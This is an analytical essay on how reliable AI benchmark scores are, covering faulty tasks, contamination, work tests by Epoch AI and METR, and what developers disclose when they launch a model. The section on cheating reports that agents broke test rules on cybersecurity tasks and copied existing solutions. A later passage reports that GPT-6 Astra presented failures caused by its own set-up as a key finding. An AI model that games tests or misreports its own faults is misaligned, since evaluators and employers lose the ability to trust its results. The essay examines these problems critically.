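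Testers who run a single version several times can also choose which result to report. Across ShellBench, 42.9% of individual attempts passed. At least one of three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%. The highest figure is relevant to someone who will read three drafts and can recognise the good one, and the lowest to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. A published score of "60%" is hard to interpret unless we know which of these measures the tester used.

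### Agents that cheat

Agents sometimes break the rules of a test to get a better result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses an AI model to search the records of each run for cheating. This monitor can miss cases, so the amount of cheating it finds is a lower bound.

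The Decoder reports that all the leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. The effect on a model's score depends on how often it cheats. If it cheats in 4% of runs, cheating can add at most four percentage points to its score, and probably less, since some attempts fail and others occur in runs where the model would have succeeded honestly. If it cheats in more than half of its runs, we can learn very little from the score unless somebody has checked the runs.

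A low rate of detected cheating isn't completely reassuring, because AISI has warned that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder. The simplest precaution is to count every detected case as a failure and publish the number of cases. Sometimes a tester has to abandon the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis removed the coding test SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

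### Faulty tasks

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tasks as well as contamination. It examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the tasks, was that the tests required details the description didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described only one problem to fix, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

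Faults like these should make scores too low. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, so a model that knew nothing about the hidden requirements should have trouble scoring much above 84%. Yet in June the blog Digital Applied gave a score of 95% for Claude Fable 5. If all 500 tasks counted, Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones, even if it passed every other task. The score doesn't show whether Fable 5 remembered the original solutions, was good at guessing what the tests required, or the engineers judged some tasks too harshly.

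OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Leading models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions made some tasks unfairly hard. Other tests were too lenient and accepted unfinished work, which makes scores too high. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents found it in only 4.1%. AI models can evidently help to find faulty tasks, but they seem to overlook some that are too easy to pass.

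Faults in a test don't necessarily change which model comes first. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96). The original version therefore ranked the agents fairly well, but its scores were a poor measure of how much of the work they could do.

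A sound task can also give a misleading impression. In one ShellBench task, the agent must pick a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support the choice. The right restaurant appeared in 828 of 846 attempts, or 98%, but only 26% passed. Most of the others failed only because they left out a source. The request did ask for sources, so the task isn't really at fault, but someone who just wants to book dinner would think the agents had done well.

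Readers can't be expected to audit every test themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing reviews, which Stewart described as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart announced that Epoch AI had graded one more benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", while four others lacked enough information for a verdict. Eight reviews are too few for general conclusions, but it is a bad sign that Epoch AI couldn't judge half of these tests.

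Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels that test "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the test's tasks contained errors. OpenAI's audit implied 16%, even though it left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably. The gap suggests that careful reviewers can disagree, or miss many errors the first time.

Epoch still runs the test, without network access, and uses only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its computers. Leaving out the other 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably changes it much less. A bigger difference came in February 2026, when Epoch improved its scaffold and raised the limits on how much text models could process. Scores rose significantly, so its main chart now shows only results from after the change. Comparing an old score with a new one would overstate how much the models had improved.

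### What to check before trusting a score

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics and analyse the errors that models make. Readers can apply much of this advice themselves if the publisher gives them the following facts:

- **Set-up:** the exact model, its effort setting, and the name and version of the scaffold.
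- **Resources:** the time, money and software available for each task, and whether a second agent or a person helped to improve the work.
- **Attempts:** how many there were for each task, and whether the score is the average, the best result or the share of tasks passed every time.
- **Selection:** how many versions of the model the developer tested before it published a result.
- **Missing tasks:** how many tasks the model refused or the tester left out, and how these affected the score.
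- **Exposure:** when the tasks were written, whether they are public, and whether the model could search the web.
- **Marking:** who or what graded the work, and whether a pass required every criterion.
- **Known faults:** which version of the test the tester used, and how many faulty tasks it still contains.
- **Cheating:** how the tester looked for it, how often it turned up, and whether those runs counted as failures.
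- **Uncertainty:** the number of tasks and the margin of error, especially if two models are only a few points apart.

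## Do high scores mean that a model can do the job?

Even a score free of leaks, cheating and faulty tasks may be little help to an employer deciding whether to hand work over to a model. Some researchers argue that benchmarks overstate usefulness because their tasks are clean and easy to check. Others argue that scores are a good way to identify the better models, and that usefulness follows with a delay. The most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, which gave models its own staff's work three times in 2026, and from experiments in which people work with AI.

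### Why scores and usefulness might differ

Benchmark makers need tasks with a clear end point and easily marked results so that they can run their tests quickly and often. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho argues that such tasks leave out much of the vague and messy work in real jobs. His main example is GDPval, on which models matched professionals within months while AI's effect on the economy remained small.

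Training could widen the gap. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America explains that this is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. The tasks that are easiest to test are therefore also the easiest to train on, so a model would tend to do better on tests than in the rest of a job even if its developer had never looked at the tests.

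I find this argument persuasive, but the evidence for it is messy. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an analysis in which GPT-5.4 rated METR's tasks on various properties to see which properties made a task hard for AI. Simple, measurable properties were a poor description of what models are good at. But programs can score almost all of those tasks, so the analysis couldn't show how models do on work that nobody can check easily.

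The opposing argument is that a high score is good evidence of general ability, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The small economic effect then needs another explanation. Hong and colleagues, who accept much of the sceptics' case, suggest one. Work that is nearly good enough still needs a person to find and repair each mistake, so it may save the employer little. Once a model reaches the required standard, people hand over the whole task. Scores could therefore rise for years with little visible effect, and then a few more points could have a large one. The sixfold rise in the best score on the Remote Labor Index may be an early sign of this.

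Both sides would expect the top-ranked model to be among the best available for most work. But the sceptics expect models to keep failing at the open-ended parts of a job long after they score near the maximum on the tests, while those who think usefulness merely lags behind scores expect these failures to disappear one task at a time.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In February 2026, Ho picked three tasks that Epoch's staff had done, mostly from his own work, choosing ones that would be hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it, and judged whether he would use the result. He then forecast when an AI would succeed on its first try.

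| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The website in the first task lets visitors experiment with GATE, Epoch's model of how AI automation could affect economic growth. The model has over forty parameters. Claude Code quickly built a working site, but many of the site's predictions differed greatly from GATE's, and it lacked features such as a mode for comparing two sets of parameters. A visitor who had never seen the original site would have had no obvious reason to distrust the graphs.

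For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 received the results of a survey in which people had forecast AI progress in 2025, along with some of Epoch's earlier posts as examples of style. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions, and gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity. Ho sent it about forty comments over two rounds. The revised article had graphs and links but also new faults, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. So many small errors remained that Ho would rather have started again.

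The third task takes Ho about two hours and consists mostly of tedious steps. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the whole text from Google Docs, so it read the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

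Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the website, but he expects AI to take longer to master writing. One reason is that AI developers have more to gain from coding. He counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States with a median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay makes the software market about nine times as large. The other reason, which the sceptics also give, is that it's hard to measure whether a model's writing has improved.

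Results at the end of 2026 will not test Ho's forecasts well, because he expects that AI will probably not have completed any of the three tasks by then. If the outcomes were independent, his numbers would imply only a 23% chance of at least one success. Three failures would also fit the forecasts of someone who expected no progress at all. His assumption about software has held up so far, since he expected time horizons of roughly a day by the end of the year and METR has since reported up to 27 hours.

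### Epoch's test of eleven tasks

The agents Ho used are now out of date. In October, Epoch expanded his trial into the Epoch Automation Reports, in which it holds newer models to the standards it sets for its employees. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

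Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first place, meeting 65% of the rubric's criteria on average. Epoch would consider a task safe to automate if a model scored 100%. The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did poorly even on the well-defined tasks.

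Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing these jobs, because models may be meeting the easier criteria. In research design, for example, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out. If a human employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

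The most worrying failure came from a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set their token budget (the limit on how much text a model can process) too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra didn't identify this as a fault in its own set-up and presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose one of the tested models answers correctly in 80% of the runs it finishes. If the budget cuts off 22% of its runs at random and these count as failures, its score drops to about 62%. The report would look complete, and its arithmetic could be correct. A reader would discover the problem only by asking why so many answers were missing, which is the kind of judgement an employer expects from a researcher.

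Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design was easier to spot. It received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple one. A program could have checked the numbers in Fable's chart, but that would have been little help, because the model's mistake was including too much.

Epoch removed one task from the test because models had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch partly automates this step in its daily work. This is good evidence for the view that usefulness follows with a delay, because an employer changed its own process once a model met its standard.

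Removing the chart task also makes the results look slightly worse. If it had counted equally with the other 11 tasks and Fable 5.1 had earned full marks on it, the model's average would have been about 68%. The difference would grow if Epoch kept removing every task that it automates. Models could then do half of the original work and still fail every task left in the test.

In November, Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard for an employee, so leading the index does not guarantee that a model can take over this work. But a model would fail whether it met 66% of the criteria or 95%, so the result is weak evidence about how quickly models are approaching that standard.

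All these results come from one small research organisation. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are too few to separate models with similar scores, and Epoch's work includes more research design than most office jobs. The rule against human help is strict, since a new employee would normally get comments on a first draft. Ho did give comments and still couldn't use the article, but he was working with a much older model. I would trust the test to show whether Epoch can hand these tasks to AI, but I would be much more careful about applying it to, say, an insurance company.

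### Judgement and teamwork

METR found a similar weakness in November, when Kinniment and colleagues published results for tasks that require judgement as well as for the checkable tasks used to measure time horizons. In one task, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

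However, METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings and the staff's verdict can both be right if a design can be competent but not worth the time to build. The improvement counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' view, that better scores on checkable work bring no gains elsewhere. But it is hard to predict from a few such ratings when models will produce designs that METR wants to use.

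OpenAI has found the same difference inside the company. Its models do worse on real tasks employees assign them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret this. The employees' tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to checking, such as needing knowledge of OpenAI's own code.

Most work tests also leave out colleagues. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 240 small-team tasks. They based 94 on real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the other 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. Each model first tried a task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solved alone counted towards its score. It then did the task in a team where one member caused trouble, for example by withholding a crucial fact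 or pushing for a dangerous shortcut.

Every model scored 20 to 47 points lower when the teammate caused trouble than when everyone on the team behaved well. Leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests of whether they would refuse unsafe shortcuts and report misconduct, but only 45% of those in which they had to bring an upset colleague who had withdrawn back into the work. In negotiations, they asked what the teammate needed in 99% of runs but accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%.

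The difficult teammate follows a fixed script, so these percentages may not carry over to real offices. Even so, they are decent evidence that a model capable of a task can still fail at it when only someone else knows the necessary information. A test that gives the model all the files it needs would not reveal this problem.

The same study gives some support to those who trust scores for ranking models. General capability predicted much of how well the models worked in a team, and most of the open-weight models were well behind the leading closed ones. But the prediction was less reliable for models of similar ability. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 on Epoch's index in late October, but Argon scored 76.6 as a teammate and Fable 5.1 about 65.5.

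### Do better models help people get more done?

A model that can't finish a job alone may still make the person doing it much faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were roughly 1.8 times as fast.

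People who trust scores would predict this sort of result, because the model with the better scores was also more useful. But both groups used AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without one. It also covers only one task, with an easily measured result. And we can't infer the size of the gain from a benchmark, since Fable 5's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was almost four times Opus 4.6's, while its users in the pilot were less than twice as fast.

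Comparing people with and without AI has become difficult. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. It began a new experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, but it doesn't trust the new data. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. Those developers probably benefit from AI more than most.

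Suppose, for example, that AI saves 40 developers half their time and another 60 a tenth of theirs, for an average saving of 26%. If 30 of the first group refuse to take part, the average among those who remain is only 16%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The pilot avoids the main problem by giving everyone an AI model, but this means it doesn't measure what people can do without one.

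A large gain in coding speed may produce a much smaller gain in finished software, because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them and deal with users. If coding takes 40% of a team's time and a model doubles its speed, the team can release only 25% more software, assuming everything else takes as long as before.

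A company that counted changes to its code would therefore overstate the benefit to its customers. Developers could also raise the count by splitting one change into two. The difference may shrink as firms reorganise their work or models learn to do the other steps, but higher scores on coding tests alone wouldn't remove it.

### Ranking models or handing over the work

An employer might use a score to decide which model to try first or whether a model can do the work without a person, and much of this disagreement goes away once we separate the two uses. The evidence that scores help with the first decision is fairly good. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 lead both Epoch's index and the much harder GDPx. In October, the two models that did best on Epoch's own work were within three points of the top of the index.

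Scores are much less help with the second decision, whether to give a model the job at all. A model can lead every ranking and still not be good enough. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, is first on GDPx with only 19.3%. To make this decision from a score, an employer has to know what standard the work must meet, how often the model meets it, and how much it costs to catch the failures.

The time it takes to check a model's work can matter more than the model's score. Suppose a task takes an employee 10 hours. Briefing a model takes half an hour and checking its work takes one hour, and if the model fails, the employee does the whole task themselves. Using the model saves time on average if it succeeds more than 15% of the time. If checking takes eight hours instead, because the employee has to retrace every step, the model needs to succeed more than 85% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment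 is closer to the eight-hour case, and the cluttered chart is closer to the one-hour case.

Checking may become harder as models improve. Mollick finds that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a busy manager to notice.

Even when a score is used only to rank models, it leaves out things that users care about. Kan and colleagues report that many people on social media preferred Gemini 4 Neon to GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra scored nearly twice as high on GDPx. They think these opinions reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, and that few of the people posting have problems hard enough to show the difference in ability. They also agree that OpenAI's newest models are very unpleasant to use. A company whose staff will spend all day with a model could reasonably choose the more pleasant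 one, as long as it can do their work.

Some workers already delegate individual tasks to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults, and 20% said that AI now handles at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. The data are self-reported, and the tasks may be small. But the result is consistent with the removal of the chart task from Epoch's test. In that case, AI took over one step and the designers kept the rest of their work.

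A job can also change as AI takes over parts of it, which makes it hard to predict from a list of tasks when the whole job will be automated. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which the staff write questions in advance. If Claude became better at writing them, the hard part would be following the guest's answers during the recording and asking good follow-up questions. For the same reason, he doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do his three tasks. He expects to spend a few more years managing AI models and working on whatever they still do badly.

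## What do developers publish about their own models' abilities?

Developers test their models before anyone outside can use them, so they usually publish the first evidence of what a new model can do. They spread this evidence over several documents with different purposes.

### The documents

A launch post compares the new model with its rivals and describes its most impressive achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, lists designing three working electronic devices, solving two open problems in black hole physics, and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such examples show what a model can do, but not how often it fails at similar tasks.

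A system card, which Google calls a model card, is a longer technical document, mostly about safety. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the 70 pages before the chapter on severe risks cover topics such as deception, attempts to get around the safeguards, and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. The test in those pages that is closest to ordinary work is HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, which appears in a chapter of about two pages. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the tracked capabilities are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

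Anthropic's cards also contain results from ordinary capability tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes Vending-Bench, in which the model runs a simulated vending machine business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected the effort setting reported for Fable 5's best Vending-Bench result from "max" to "high".

In a risk report, a developer argues that the dangers of its models are acceptable. Anthropic's August 2026 report, for instance, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low.

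Developers also publish usage studies based on their customers' conversations. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that more than 70% of messages on its consumer plans were unrelated to work.

Customer testimonials usually appear in the launch post, next to the benchmark scores.

### Three launches compared

The table compares the launch material for three recent models.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
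|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of work | AutomationBench, AA-Briefcase, Remote Labor Index, coding | Agents' Last Exam, AutomationBench, coding, and internal design, data science and database tasks | AutomationBench, Legal Research Bench, Tax Agent Bench, coding |
| Who built them | Outside organisations | Outside organisations and OpenAI | Mostly outside organisations |
| Scaffold | Left to the system card | Described for some tests | Google's Antigravity for the coding index |
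| Effort | Highest available, with exceptions marked | Best result at any setting | Highest setting for the overall index |
| Cost | Price per token | Price per token, and time per task on one test | Price per token, and cost per task relative to Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Rivals | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with many gaps | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol |

Anthropic and OpenAI give no margin of error for any score in their tables, and neither shows a piece of work that its new model did badly. OpenAI compares Astra with people only on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments, where Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. Anthropic reports one test that includes a human standard, the Remote Labor Index.

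That result is probably the most important in any of these tables. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports an automation rate of 41.3% for the model, or about 99 of the 240 projects. The same page lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The best score on the public leaderboard is still Fable 5's 15.8%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major releases, thinks the gain is large enough to show that Fable 5.2 can do work that AI previously could not (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

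The page doesn't state whether people or an automated judge graded the projects. In July, a judge of that kind overrated new models by up to 12 points. Even with 12 points subtracted, Fable 5.2's score is still well above July's best result. AI can evidently do far more freelance work than the public leaderboard suggests.

Developers do publish some results in which their own models lose. Anthropic's table shows Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. It also shows the cheaper Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office assignments, when graders compare finished work (1,800 Elo to 1,785). Fable 5.2 meets more of the rubric, however. Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

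OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but its own table lists the model at 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). A developer gains little by hiding a bad result on a test run by Artificial Analysis or Zapier, because they publish their rankings themselves, but it has more freedom to leave out bad results on tests that nobody else runs.

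Gaps in a table can also be misleading. Of the ten tests of computer use and professional work in OpenAI's post, Fable 5.1 has a score on three and Gemini 3.8 Flash on one. The gaps aren't necessarily deliberate, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 came out only two days before the one for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's comparison also went out of date quickly, because OpenAI released Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out.

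Results also depend on which rivals a developer chooses for comparison. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a frontier-level model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026), Google showed it beating Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on most of the listed tests. Neither rival is its maker's most powerful model. The comparison is reasonable for a buyer with a limited budget, since Neon's token prices are much closer to Sol's than to GPT-6.2 Astra's. But someone who reads only that Google has beaten OpenAI and Anthropic would wrongly think Neon had beaten their most powerful models.

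Google also cited outside rankings in which Neon wasn't first, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). Neon came third on the Artificial Analysis index and second on the Vals Index, but first on AutomationBench with 56.3%.

Open-weight developers have a further reason to describe their methods, because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and try to repeat the results. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with a model card that contained more detail about test set-up than most launch posts. Moonshot named the scaffolds it used for the coding tests, averaged those scores over five runs, and warned that its ordinary chat product might not reproduce the results. But the tests were mainly exams, web searches and coding problems, so an accountant or architect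 would have learned little from them.

### What the footnotes change

Anthropic normally reports a model's score at the highest effort setting, while OpenAI reports the best score at any setting. These rules can produce quite different scores for the same model. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scores 33.4% on the visual test GDP.pdf at high effort but 28.0% at the higher "xhigh" setting. OpenAI's rule would give the first score and Anthropic's the second.

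Scores in the same row of a developer's comparison table don't always come from the same tasks. Anthropic's table shows 76.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, each lab's score is based on its own tasks, so the 15-point gap is weak evidence that Anthropic's model is better. Most customers can't use Mythos 5.2. They get Fable 5.2, which sends many cybersecurity questions to an older model.

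OpenAI's table lists scores of 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of attacks on recently discovered software flaws. According to a footnote, Sol scored low because of the test's 300-turn limit, and it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that higher figure, compared with about 7 times the one in the table.

OpenAI published some of GPT-6.2 Astra's results only as leads over other models, including the results on Agents' Last Exam that Newsroom America reported. GPT-6 Astra's launch post gave its score on that test as 59.3%, so the leads imply scores of about 64.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 59% for Fable 5.2.

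This method works only if the old score hasn't changed. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September, but Anthropic's November table lists it at 68.1%. OpenAI later announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra and set a new record. Adding nine points to 64.6% gives 73.6%, which is below Fable 5.2's 74.6%, so OpenAI presumably started from 68.1%, which would give a record score of 77.1%. OpenAI didn't publish the new score, which would have removed the doubt.

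Claims about cost need the same care. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. Because both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the twentyfold difference must come mainly from how much text each model processed, which depends heavily on the effort setting. Running Fable 5.2 at a lower setting might make the difference much smaller, but it might also lower the model's score.

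Anthropic's table doesn't include cost per task, so a buyer has to get that from an outside tester. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model scores 65 on the firm's index and averages $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. The firm's figures for Neon are 61, $6.44 and 21 minutes. Fable 5.2 therefore costs about four times as much per task for four more points, which many businesses would not find worthwhile.

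### Private tests and satisfied customers

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reports results on three internal sets of work tasks. Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 50.0% to 47.4% in design, 40.9% to 30.5% in data science and 63.9% to 42.7% in database migration. Rivals can't train on these tasks, but OpenAI gave Astra what it calls "targeted training for professional environments", and outsiders can't check how similar that training was to the tests. Outsiders also can't tell whether a design score of 50% means half of the designs were usable or the average design was half right.

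These results are probably more reliable for comparing two OpenAI models than for comparing them with Claude. They don't show how much work a design studio could delegate.

Testimonials are closer to a buyer's situation, because the customers tried the model on their own work. In OpenAI's post, the legal AI company Harvey praises Astra for separating documents from established records and for pointing out unsupported assumptions, which are specific abilities a law firm can check. Jane Street, a trading firm, reports record results on its internal coding benchmarks but doesn't give a score or the number of tasks. The video company Higgsfield AI found that Astra used "up to" 20% fewer tokens than other models, which is the best case, not the average.

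OpenAI had an incentive to quote satisfied customers, and some of them sell products built on its models. Cognition, for example, added Astra to its coding agent on launch day. Mowshowitz believes AI wrote the testimonials for Fable 5.2, though he finds them more substantial than earlier ones. A testimonial would be much better evidence if the customer reported how many jobs it had tried, what share of the results it could use, and what went wrong with the rest.

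### What developers learn from their own staff

A developer can watch thousands of its own skilled employees use its models on real work, which no outside tester can do. The results it publishes from this tend to be more modest than the claims in its launch posts.

In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported figures from Google DeepMind showing that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The share of AI-written code therefore greatly overstates how much work AI completed alone. The 88% is also hard to interpret, because a programmer could have contributed anything from a sentence of guidance to a rewrite of half the change. The time people spent on each change would be a more useful measure.

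Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and reports that internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

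The most informative work test in these documents may be part of Anthropic's assessment of biological risk for Mythos 5.2. Groups of people used the model on research problems, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. The same estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

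No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the sixteen-hour figure, which is two working days, does not show that scientists now work seven times as fast. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic finds "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that is only superficially relevant and overestimating the novelty of small changes to existing work. It concludes that the model is very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging which technical details matter.

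Employers need results like this one, which covers a defined piece of work, estimates the time saved, rates the quality and explains the weaknesses. Anthropic produced it because it was worried about biological weapons. The launch material contains nothing comparable for tax, architecture or nursing.

### Why publish, and why hold back?

Detailed tests are useful to developers even if nobody else sees them. If a model loses marks because it ignores tax deadlines, its developer knows what to train next. OpenAI has shown that further training can raise a model's GDPval score. Detailed results can also win customers, especially in fields like law and finance, where mistakes are expensive. Developers also need them to decide whether a model requires stronger safeguards.

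Publishing detailed results is riskier for a developer than using them privately. If it reports that its model gets 60% of insurance claims wrong while its rivals publish nothing about insurance, it will get the bad headlines even if their models are worse. Its rivals will also learn where its model is weak. And if it releases the tasks it had privately used to guide its own training, they can train on them too.

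Developers also have reason to emphasise a model's strengths in some documents and its weaknesses in others. Launch posts are meant to sell the model, so the company wants it to look as capable as possible. In a risk assessment, the company benefits if the model looks limited, because high ability can mean crossing a threshold that requires stricter safeguards. This doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos 5.2's failures of judgement, but its claims are most convincing when they go against the company's incentive, such as a weakness in a launch post or a dangerous ability in a risk report.

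Clearer thresholds would make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a developer has applied them fairly. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data on biological risk without explaining what result would have crossed the next threshold. He agrees with the company's decision on biology but disputes its conclusion that Mythos 5.2 stays below a threshold for automating AI research.

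Developers can also stop reporting scores on a test. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, under pressure from Google and Anthropic, it stressed the model's performance on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks. Nine months later, OpenAI left GDPval out of its post about GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because the test had become too easy. But OpenAI both built the test and decided when to stop reporting it, and outsiders can't tell whether the next score would have been disappointing.

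### Are the reasons for withholding detail good ones?

Security is a good reason to keep some results private. A detailed account of how a model broke into a browser could help criminals, as could parts of the biology tests. But security hardly justifies withholding a list of mistakes in spreadsheets or floor plans.

Protecting tests from contamination is a better reason to keep ordinary tasks private. Still, a developer can publish pass rates for each occupation, describe common failures and release a few old tasks without revealing the rest. OpenAI did something like this with GDPval.

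Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding details of a test. A company might lose an advantage by publishing its training methods or a customer's files, but a reader mainly needs the scaffold, effort setting, cost and grading method. OpenAI published the instructions it gave Astra for the coding test FrontierCode, so such details aren't always too sensitive to share.

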